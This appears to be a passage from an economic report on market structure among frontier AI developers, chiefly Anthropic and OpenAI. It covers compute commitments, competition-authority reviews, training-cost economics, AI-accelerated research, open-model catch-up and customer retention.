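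Its predictions are more useful because outsiders can test them. Developers with more products of their own should have larger gaps between the service in their own applications and the service they sell. These gaps should widen once customers find it costly to leave. Assistants should steer users towards the developer's own tools more often when the steering is hard to observe. The harm should be greatest where applications depend most on inference. If developers reserve their best models for selected partners, customers should split into two groups according to the capability they can use, and this difference should last longer than differences in speed.

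An auditor could test the first prediction by sending identical requests through a developer's own application and through its paid interface at the same time of day. The auditor would repeat this for months to separate deliberate discrimination from a temporary shortage of chips. The paper found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured Claude Code.

The OECD also warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large companies. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos Preview model to about 12 partners, which excluded around 95% of its paying customers. But *The Inference Bottleneck* treats this as a legitimate restriction subject to review, because the partners included Google and Microsoft and Anthropic gave security reasons.

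### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $500 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* is at the low end. Fortune published two more totals on the day Anthropic's filing became public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion of deals lasting one to 20 years to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Both of its figures include the whole $120.5 billion for SpaceX, much of which Anthropic could avoid by cancelling.

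The filing's own total for Anthropic's compute commitments was blank at first but was $900.9 billion by the amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that, $451.2 billion, is for leases that had not started by the end of September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on conditions such as the landlord obtaining permits. The filing's table of obligations excludes the estimate for future TPU capacity.

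The firmest part of the $900.9 billion total is the minimum of $276.2 billion, about 31%, that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the compute. Anthropic can end those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, although it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable, but its tally leaves out data-centre leases, so neither figure is a share of the $900.9 billion.

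SpaceX's maximum is much less firm. Anthropic's spending should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, but if Anthropic left as soon as the agreements allow, it would pay at most about $22 billion from then on.

### Securing supply, shutting out rivals or taking a risk

Anthropic has a good reason to reserve compute, because a shortage forced it to buy expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. But contracts that secure one developer's supply could leave too little for others. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed compute contracts that AIStockWire counted. This share overstates their control of compute, because it omits what companies such as Google and Meta own and use themselves.

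There is little sign so far that Anthropic's contracts are meant to exclude rivals. A developer that bought compute to keep it from others would leave some of it idle, and Anthropic has run short of compute. Its main suppliers can also sell to its competitors. Amazon supplies OpenAI, and OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips. OpenAI, by contrast, had an exclusive contract with Microsoft, which was its only cloud provider until January 2025 and kept a right of first refusal on new capacity until that October.

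Long commitments can increase the supply of computing capacity. The yearly value of Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a smaller cloud company, is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, and Nscale could hardly finance that much construction without such a customer. But new data centres take years to build, and in the meantime larger developers may have reserved the capacity a small developer needs.

The risk to Anthropic itself is easier to measure. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that by June customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its commitments from October 2027 through 2030 average about $117 billion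 a year, 73% more than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its stock-market listing in November raised about $94 billion, though some of that went to existing shareholders. It can therefore meet the next year's payments even if growth stops, but it would need more revenue to keep up with the later ones for long. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

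If growth did fall short, Anthropic's suppliers would have much more power over the company. Amazon and Google could demand more shares or other concessions in return for easier terms. But they would also lose if Anthropic failed, because they own shares in it and would struggle to replace such a large customer.

### What the FTC and the CMA found

In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had by then invested more than $20 billion in the two developers. In return they received shares of profit or revenue, along with some consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

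The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make compute and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, make it costly for the partners to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the partners' technology and business. The staff did not order any changes or find that the partnerships broke the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed five partnerships as possible mergers. To count as a merger, a partnership must give the investor at least "material influence" over the other company. The CMA found no such influence in Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral or in Google's with Anthropic. It closed the Amazon–Anthropic case because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the companies' overlapping UK business was too small. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the start-up Inflection's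 staff as a merger but cleared it as unlikely to harm competition.

The Microsoft–OpenAI case was the hardest to decide. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA therefore decided four of the five cases on jurisdiction, without fully assessing the effects on competition.

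These findings predate the 2026 investments and most of the contracts in Anthropic's filing. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, argue that investigations lasting three to five years are too slow for AI and call for fast-track reviews of major partnerships. The British cases suggest that legal definitions of a merger are a bigger obstacle than slow reviews, since even the Microsoft–OpenAI review took only about 15 months. The definitions matter because a supplier can have a large financial interest in a developer, and considerable influence over it, without voting rights.

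Anthropic's UK turnover is probably now high enough to meet the threshold for merger review, which has risen to £100 million. Anthropic would have passed that figure in 2025 if about 3% of its revenue came from the UK. To review a new deal, the CMA would still have to show that Amazon or Google had material influence over Anthropic, which is harder if the investor holds only a limited number of non-voting shares.

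## Why training costs favour a few large developers

The market for frontier models might support only a few developers, even if suppliers treated them all alike, because each must pay for training before its first sale. The number depends on what a competitive model costs relative to what customers will pay, and developers partly choose that cost themselves.

### How costs fall with size

A firm has economies of scale if its average cost falls as it produces more. The earlier invented model costs $1 billion to train and $1 a unit to serve, so for Q units

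average cost = $1 billion / Q + $1

| Units sold in the market | Average cost, one developer | Total cost, one developer | Total cost, two developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $3.00 | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2 billion | $1.50 | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| 10 billion | $1.10 | $11 billion | $12 billion |

The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a firm's average cost is close to its lowest possible level. If "close" means within 10% of the $1 floor, the minimum efficient scale here is 10 billion units, so a market of 30 billion units has room for three developers of efficient size.

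Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than specialised firms could. Korinek and Vipra expect them to be very large in AI, because a developer can adapt one model to copyediting, planning holidays or checking code.

Costs in a natural monopoly are subadditive, which means that one firm can produce everything the market wants more cheaply than two firms could, however they split the output:

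C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is total cost. The example meets this condition at every size, since a second developer always adds $1 billion. But at 10 billion units that is only 9% more, a small price for competition if a monopolist would charge $3.

### Compute, data and talent

Korinek and Vipra trace the fixed cost of a frontier model to compute, data and skilled staff. The compute used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years. Data was becoming harder to collect, since 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Google, Meta and xAI, however, could train on material from their own platforms. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them.

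Data is the most disputed part of this account. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) argues that competition authorities exaggerate the danger that control of data will lead to monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems whose answers software can check. Progress then depends less on users' conversations than on how many good training environments engineers build. They are probably right about user data, which Korinek and Vipra had already called a minor source of quality. But building these environments and training models in them takes engineers and compute, so much of the fixed cost remains.

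As of November 2024, these costs had not prevented fierce competition. On a leaderboard where users compare two models' answers, OpenAI's top-ranked model would have beaten Anthropic's fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time. Sixteen developers had built models that passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Korinek and Vipra had two concerns about how long competition would last. First, the market might tip, as several digital platform markets did, when losses drive out most competitors and the survivors start to earn monopoly profits. Network effects, one cause of tipping, are weaker in AI because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, but economies of scale and users' reluctance to switch remain. Second, vertical integration with cloud companies or office-software makers could shut out rivals, though it could also lower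 prices by removing double markups.

Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but better models make the market larger. Whether the market tips depends partly on which effect is stronger, which the paper leaves open.

### When training budgets grow with the market

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why a larger market may not support more firms. If technology determines the cost of entry, as with a standard factory, more demand does bring in more firms. But it may not when buyers pay for quality and firms can improve quality through fixed spending, such as research or advertising. The same improvement earns more in a larger market, so every firm spends more on it. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, endogenous because competition determines it and sunk because firms can't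 recover it.

A simple model of a contest, which is not Sutton's own, shows the effect. Let S be what customers pay each year above the cost of inference, and let developer i's share of it depend on its training budget T:

share of developer i = T_i^r / (T_1^r + ... + T_n^r)

Here r measures how strongly customers reward training. A developer that spends 1% more than a rival sells about r% more. Each developer raises its budget until the last dollar brings in just a dollar. With n identical developers, that happens at

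T = r × (n − 1) / n² × S

Each developer collects S / n, so all of them can cover their budgets only if

n ≤ r / (r − 1)

when r is above 1. The size of the market has dropped out. With r at 1.5, three developers are viable however much customers spend.

| | Paid above inference cost | Training budget of each | Viable developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology fixes the training cost | $30 billion | $5 billion | 6 |
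| The same, after demand doubles | $60 billion | $5 billion | 12 |
| Developers compete on quality, r = 1.5 | $30 billion | $10 billion | 3 |
| The same, after demand doubles | $60 billion | $20 billion | 3 |

A fourth developer would lose money at any budget because it could earn back at most 76 cents per dollar spent on training. The limit is sensitive to r, rising to six developers when r is 1.2 and eleven when r is 1.1. There is no such limit if r is 1 or less, and only one developer can survive if r is above 2.

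Nobody has measured r for AI models, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Under the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times as much training compute lowers a language model's prediction error by only about 11%. Customers may still pay a great deal for that improvement if it lets an agent finish a job that a slightly weaker model would fail. Zhang and colleagues found that programmers quickly abandon older models but found no such decline in translation, which suggests that r is high for programming and low for translation.

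### How many developers current revenue can support

Anthropic's spending has risen with its revenue, as Sutton's theory predicts, though not in proportion. The 2026 figures below assume that inference costs 15% of revenue and that the rest of the compute goes to research.

| Period | Revenue ($ billions) | Research compute ($ billions) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, average quarter | 1.15 | 1.0 | 89% |
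| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 2.7 | 57% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 3.9 | 33% |

The falling share suggests that revenue was growing faster than training costs. The share may have stopped falling in the third quarter, when total compute spending rose by 77% and revenue by 47%, although expensive short-term compute explains part of the rise in spending.

Industry revenue has also grown quickly. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or 15-fold over the two years. Spending on training compute would have grown nine- to tenfold over the same period if it had followed the earlier trend that Korinek and Vipra cite. At those rates, the market could support about 1.6 times as many developers at the end of the period as at the start.

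The number itself follows from a rough formula:

viable developers = revenue × margin over inference / yearly cost of staying at the frontier

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's first-quarter revenue, both converted to yearly rates, add up to about $90 billion. The table uses two margins because free users probably make OpenAI's margin lower than Anthropic's 85%. Costs include everything except inference and the $2 billion donation charge.

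| Yearly cost per developer | Viable at an 85% margin | Viable at a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $52 billion (Anthropic's third-quarter rate) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| $23 billion (Anthropic's first-quarter rate) | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| $5 billion (an invented low-cost follower) | 15 | 11 |

These estimates assume that developers split the revenue equally, that more competition would not lower prices, and that no developer has other funding. They exclude the revenue of Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers, as well as OpenAI's growth since the spring, so the true numbers are higher. Even so, the market's revenue could hardly fund many developers with budgets like Anthropic's.

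Despite the cost of training, the OECD counted eight developers at the frontier in April 2026. Google and Meta can pay for training out of advertising profits, investors cover the losses of others, and some developers spend far less than Anthropic. If investors stopped covering these losses, the number of frontier developers could fall. It would fall less if all the developers cut their budgets together, but a developer that cut its budget alone would lose customers.

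### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal models makes the fastest progress on the next ones. This would be another source of increasing returns, because success with one generation of models would lower the cost of developing the next.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would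 not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

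How much of this advantage a smaller developer could match depends on what else research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, including the work of AI agents, if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a developer whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas, and that, allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments. Anthropic's rapidly growing compute bill makes that argument plausible. If Tadepalli is right, a small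 developer that rents AI agents gets the extra labour but still lacks the compute to test the agents' ideas.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 of AI a day.

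A developer may pay much less for its own staff's AI use than a rival would. If inference costs 15% of the list price, as it appears to at Anthropic, AI use that costs a customer $23,000 costs the developer about $3,450. This advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the developer could have sold the same computing to customers at the full price.

Anthropic has told investors to expect this kind of acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic warned in its share-listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic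 announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### When a lead widens

Faster research at one developer does not by itself produce a growing lead, because rivals speed up too and learn from what the leader does. Let G be the leader's advantage, in years of progress at the old pace. A simple way to describe how it changes is

yearly change in G = k + λG − φG

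The constant k is the extra progress the leader makes from having more money or staff, λ is how much each year of lead speeds up its research, and φ is the rate at which knowledge reaching the follower closes the gap. If φ is larger than λ, the lead settles at k / (φ − λ). Otherwise it grows without limit.

Suppose k and λ are both 0.5. If φ, the rate at which knowledge leaks, is 1.5, the leader ends up half a year ahead. If secrecy reduces φ to 0.75, the lead grows to two years, and if φ is 0.5 or lower, the lead keeps growing without limit. A moderate change in how fast knowledge leaks can therefore matter more than a large difference in budgets.

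Keeping the best model in-house raises λ, while selling it lowers λ because rivals can then use it for their own research. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest giving outsiders timely access to the leading companies' best tools and requiring developers to share research results when it is safe to do so. φ rises when staff change employers and when rivals train on a model's outputs. Anthropic evidently thinks φ matters, since it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

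AI can also make imitation easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. A developer that is behind can use such a model to check a rival's published ideas much faster, but this doesn't help with ideas the rival keeps secret.

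The leader's advantage can grow even when all developers speed up equally. If followers stay six months behind while everyone's progress doubles in speed, that gap equals a year of progress at the old pace. METR's assessment covers one company, so it cannot show whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google.

### Whether models are a natural monopoly

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, applied natural monopoly theory to machine learning before ChatGPT existed. The argument relies on economies of scale and on data, because the first company in a market collects data from its users before any competitor can. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, add that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. They discuss remedies including price regulation and publicly provided AI.

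Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost matters only relative to demand. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with about $5 billion for inference and OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. On those numbers, a second developer duplicates only a modest cost. But they treat the training cost as given, while Sutton argues that it grows with revenue. Duplicating only Anthropic's research compute in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost a second company $3.9 billion, or 37% of Anthropic's total costs of $10.6 billion that quarter.

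They also argue that natural monopoly can fail when a firm reaches capacity. If one factory cannot make all the ping-pong balls the world wants, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. This argument is weaker for AI models, because a developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can rent. A second developer would need the same chips and would also have to train its own model. A chip shortage limits how much AI the industry can supply, but it doesn't make training two models cheaper than training one.

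A stronger objection is that followers can imitate leading models cheaply. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a follower could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which was much better than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Critics pointed out that the $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 also excludes research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's method.

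One argument is that railways would not have stayed monopolies for long if track had halved in price every eight months. The comparison works well for older AI capabilities but less well at the frontier, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models. Cheap imitation also gives the leading developer less time to recover its training costs, which could leave fewer companies willing to pay to train a frontier model.

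Differences between customers also make a single supplier less likely. A small model that runs on a laptop can serve people who would never pay for the best one, and most tokens on OpenRouter go to models well below the best. Developers win few of these customers by spending more on training, so r is low and many developers can survive by selling to them. A market with only a few firms is therefore more likely for programming than for translation. Economies of scope make it harder for many developers to survive, because a developer that has trained a frontier model can make a smaller version at little extra cost and enter the cheap market too.

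## Tests that separate efficiency from entrenchment

A market with room for only a few developers can still serve customers well if a better developer can displace a worse one. Anthropic's 40% share of business spending in 2025 and its inference margin of about 85% do not show whether that can happen, because a company could have such figures either by offering a better product or by having customers who find it hard to leave.

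In 1973, the economist Harold Demsetz argued that efficiency could explain the link between concentration and profit, which many economists then took as a sign of collusion. A firm with lower costs or a better product takes customers from its rivals and earns more, so concentration and profit rise together. He proposed testing this by comparing the profits of large and small firms. If concentration keeps an industry's prices high, small firms benefit from those prices too and should be unusually profitable. If the large firms have lower costs or better products, only they should be unusually profitable. In US manufacturing data for 1963, Demsetz found that profit rose with concentration among the largest firms but not among the smallest.

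Frontier developers fit the same pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $0.97 billion, while OpenAI lost $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to 金融界's *67亿美元 vs 115亿美元！OpenAI被Anthropic反超* (2026). High AI prices evidently do not make every seller profitable. But two companies are a tiny sample, and OpenAI's loss includes the cost of its free users. Demsetz's test also cannot distinguish a hold over customers from a better product, because either would benefit the leader alone.

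### Reading concentration together with prices and investment

In *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2020), Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon examined concentration alongside prices, productivity, investment and how often an industry's leaders lose their places. Concentration can rise because customers have become quicker to switch to the best seller, which drives out weak firms, or because entry has become harder.

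An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why prices help to tell these causes apart. Customers spend S a year, and each firm pays a yearly cost κ to be in the market. Let h describe how softly firms compete, from 1 (Cournot competition) down to 0 (price equals marginal cost). With n identical firms and a market elasticity of 1, the Lerner index is h / n. Firms enter until the surplus each earns just covers κ, which gives

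n = √(h × S / κ)

L = √(h × κ / S)

| | Firms | HHI | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = $16 billion, κ = $1 billion, h = 1 | 4 | 2,500 | 1.33 |
| Entry becomes harder (κ = $4 billion) | 2 | 5,000 | 2.00 |
| Price competition becomes tougher (h = 0.25) | 2 | 5,000 | 1.14 |

The index doubles in both cases, but the markup rises in one and falls in the other. Covarrubias and colleagues found mostly efficient concentration in US industries in the 1990s, with tougher price competition and rising productivity among leaders. After 2000, they found, concentration was associated with higher prices, weaker investment and slower productivity growth, and leaders kept their positions more easily.

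Prices and entry costs are harder to use than the other signs. Prices are less helpful in AI because costs are falling so fast that even a monopolist would probably be cutting prices. Entry costs are ambiguous because if κ, the cost of entry, rises because frontier models need more training, the market becomes more concentrated without anyone having shut out a rival.

| What to watch | If the leader is more efficient | If the leader is entrenched |
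|---|---|---|
| Leadership and profit | They pass to whoever has the better product | They survive periods when a rival's product is better |
| Entry | New firms win paying customers | New firms stay away or sell little |
| Catching up | Followers' progress costs the leader sales or forces it to cut prices | Followers catch up slowly, or their progress has little effect |
| Switching | Customers leave when a rival offers more | Customers stay anyway |
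| Investment | Leaders keep spending to improve the product | Leaders invest little of their high profits |

### The change of revenue leader

Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter figure below comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

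| 2026 | OpenAI ($ billions) | Anthropic ($ billions) | Anthropic / OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 4.73 | 0.8 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 11.56 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | about 10 | 16.96 | 1.7 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have always calculated revenue differently, as 金融界's *季度首破100亿美元，同比增近两倍* (2026) notes. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that booking sales gross inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to companies that book net. This difference cannot explain why Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and the cloud companies would have had to keep about 88% of marketplace sales to bring its second-quarter revenue down to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. However, counting all of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models could narrow the gap if OpenAI books only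 its share of them.

Annualized revenue figures are less reliable. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's at $50 billion in October, and Sacra estimates Anthropic's at $80 billion at the end of that month. On these figures, Anthropic was 60% ahead, but the earlier, mistaken figure of $70 billion for OpenAI would have put the gap at 14%.

The reasons given for the change mostly point to efficiency. 金融界 credits Anthropic's rise largely to Claude Code, its programming tool, and also mentions slower growth in ChatGPT's user numbers. Anthropic's growth then dropped from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as OpenAI released better models and cut prices. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a "rough patch" in the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with rivals'. Customers had disliked several versions of Claude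 Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A few disappointing models would have hurt an entrenched leader less. But Anthropic was also short of compute that quarter, so some of the slowdown may reflect limited supply.

If leading firms can overtake one another but no other firm can join them, customers still benefit from the rivalry, but the group as a whole may be entrenched. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together took 69% of business spending in 2023 and 88% in 2025, even as Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

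### New developers and what they sell

Entry looks vigorous by most measures. The OECD counted 47 language-model developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years.

A developer can join those eight with a small, very cheap model, so the eight may not all be competing to make the most capable one. The OECD itself describes the market as highly oligopolistic and notes that nearly all leading models come from the United States or China.

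New developers have found it harder to win revenue than to release models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI took about 97% of the OpenRouter revenue that went to the ten largest developers in one week of September 2025. DeepSeek, the leading developer of open models by revenue, earned $76,000 that week, while Anthropic earned $2.7 million. By April 2026, open-weight models had 15% of spending on the platform, so entrants were winning some revenue.

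### How long rivals take to catch up

Nagle and Yue also measured how quickly open models match closed ones. For each week, they took the closed model with the best score on a benchmark and counted the weeks until an open model did at least as well. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average lag fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025.

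Weighted by tokens, the open models that customers used scored 89.6% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, 93% as high on a broad test of knowledge, 83% on competitive programming and 97% on a leaderboard where users vote for the better answer.

The 13-week figure is shorter than the usual time from a closed model's release to an open model that matches it. Each week, the study counts the time left until an open model matches the leading closed model, so a single closed model contributes a series of falling numbers. If a new leading closed model appeared every 14 weeks and an open model matched each one 20 weeks after its release, the count would fall from 20 to 6 before the next release reset it, for an average of 13. The study's broader statement that open models catch up within three to six months is therefore the better guide to the usual time.

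The latest average could also be too low because the data stop in September 2025. A count that began in late June could reach only about 13 weeks by then. If the average omits closed models that no open model had yet matched, it leaves out the slowest cases.

Catching up did not lead to much price competition between May and September 2025. Prices within each model family barely moved, and closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. A year later, cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI cut the prices of two of its newest models, as 金融界 reports.

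### Why customers pay for models that cheaper ones match

Closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue in the same five months. To find out whether scores and prices explained this, Nagle and Yue ran regressions of the form

log(tokens) = β₁ × log(price) + β₂ × (benchmark scores) + β₃ × open + error

where "open" separates open models from closed ones. The estimates of β₃ ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12, open models had 63% to 88% less usage than closed models with the same price and scores. The estimates were not statistically significant in the versions that let the effect of scores differ between open and closed models. The researchers also caution that these are correlations, because reputation and reliability affect usage too.

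They then looked for closed models that were both worse and more expensive than an open one. GPT-4.1, for instance, cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 0.67 on GPQA. Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 0.75, but customers used it far less. For each such model in each week from June to August 2025, the researchers calculated

saving = tokens used × (price of the closed model − price of the better open model)

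Switching all of this usage would have cut customers' spending by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how the researchers chose the replacement. The average benchmark score would have risen by 14%. The median spending cut of 71% implies savings of $24.8 billion in a world market estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025. If open models disappeared, their users would have to spend only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more on closed ones.

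The $24.8 billion is an upper limit on what society would gain, and probably a loose one. Most of it is revenue that closed developers would lose, some of which pays for training. The calculation also assumes that prices would stay the same if most of the market moved to open models, and that OpenRouter's customers are typical.

The more important question is why customers did not switch. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands, a lack of information and reluctance to use foreign models, but their data cannot separate these explanations. A customer stays with a closed model if

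(extra value of the closed model) + (cost of switching) > (money saved by switching)

where the extra value includes quality that benchmarks miss. Two very different markets can satisfy this condition. If the first term is large, customers are getting what they pay for. If the second is large, the developer could let its product fall behind and still keep them.

Unmeasured quality seems the better explanation for programmers' choices. Much of the usage in question went to Claude Sonnet and xAI's Grok Code Fast, which programmers use to edit large codebases. The study's programming benchmark consists of short competition problems, so a model could do well on it and still be poor at that work. Switching models is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, although a careful customer would still have to test the new one.

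Inertia better explains some of the rest. Customers still relied heavily on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was about a year old. Nagle and Yue point out that some could also have saved money by switching to a newer closed model. Their habits evidently had little to do with whether a model was open.

On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from an average of 21% in the 2025 study to 48% in April 2026, and their share of spending rose from 4% to 15%. These shares imply that an open token cost 17% as much as a closed one in 2025 and 19% as much in 2026, so a larger discount does not explain the shift. Either open models improved in ways that customers noticed, or customers came to know and trust them.

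Sacra reports that American hosts now offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 on US servers and promise not to keep customers' data. If worries about China had been the main obstacle to using Chinese models, use of those models should grow most among customers who choose such hosts.

Comparing new customers with old ones would give a more direct answer, because a new customer has nothing to switch from. Benjamin Handel used this idea in a 2013 study of health insurance at a large American company, where new employees had to choose a plan but existing ones kept theirs unless they acted. He estimated an average switching cost of about $2,000. OpenRouter's account records would allow a similar test. If 80% of established accounts but only 40% of new ones used closed models for the same kind of work, switching costs would matter a lot. If both figures were close to 80%, quality or trust would be a more likely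 explanation.

### What a retention rate of 900% means

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. 许 explains that this compares what a group of existing customers spent in a quarter with what the same customers spent a year earlier. A customer who used to spend $1 now spends $9 on average. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 500%. It looks like evidence of a powerful hold over customers, but it combines two very different quantities:

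net revenue retention = (1 − d) × g

Here d is the share of last year's spending that came from customers who have since left, and g is the factor by which the remaining customers have multiplied their spending. The result is 900% if nobody leaves and everybody spends nine times as much, or if customers responsible for half of last year's spending leave and the others spend 18 times as much.

A customer that spends nine times as much on Anthropic's models as it once did may still be moving away from them. If its total spending on AI has grown fifteenfold, Anthropic's share has fallen by 40%. Use may also have risen only because AI agents can now do more of the customer's work.

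New customers are better evidence of Anthropic's appeal because they had no ties to it when they chose it. Second-quarter revenue was 14.7 times that of a year earlier. If the 900% applied to all existing customers in that quarter, they would account for about 61% of revenue, and customers who joined within the year for the other 39%.

Data on departures would be more informative than net retention. The simplest measure is gross retention, which counts money lost when customers leave or cut back but ignores increases. Timing matters as well, because a low departure rate means little while a company has the best product. An economist could estimate

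departure rate = a + b × (rival's lead in quality for the price)

separately for each kind of customer. A large b would show that customers leave when they can do better elsewhere, and a b near zero would suggest that they are stuck. The third quarter of 2026 would be a good period to study because Anthropic's models had lost ground.

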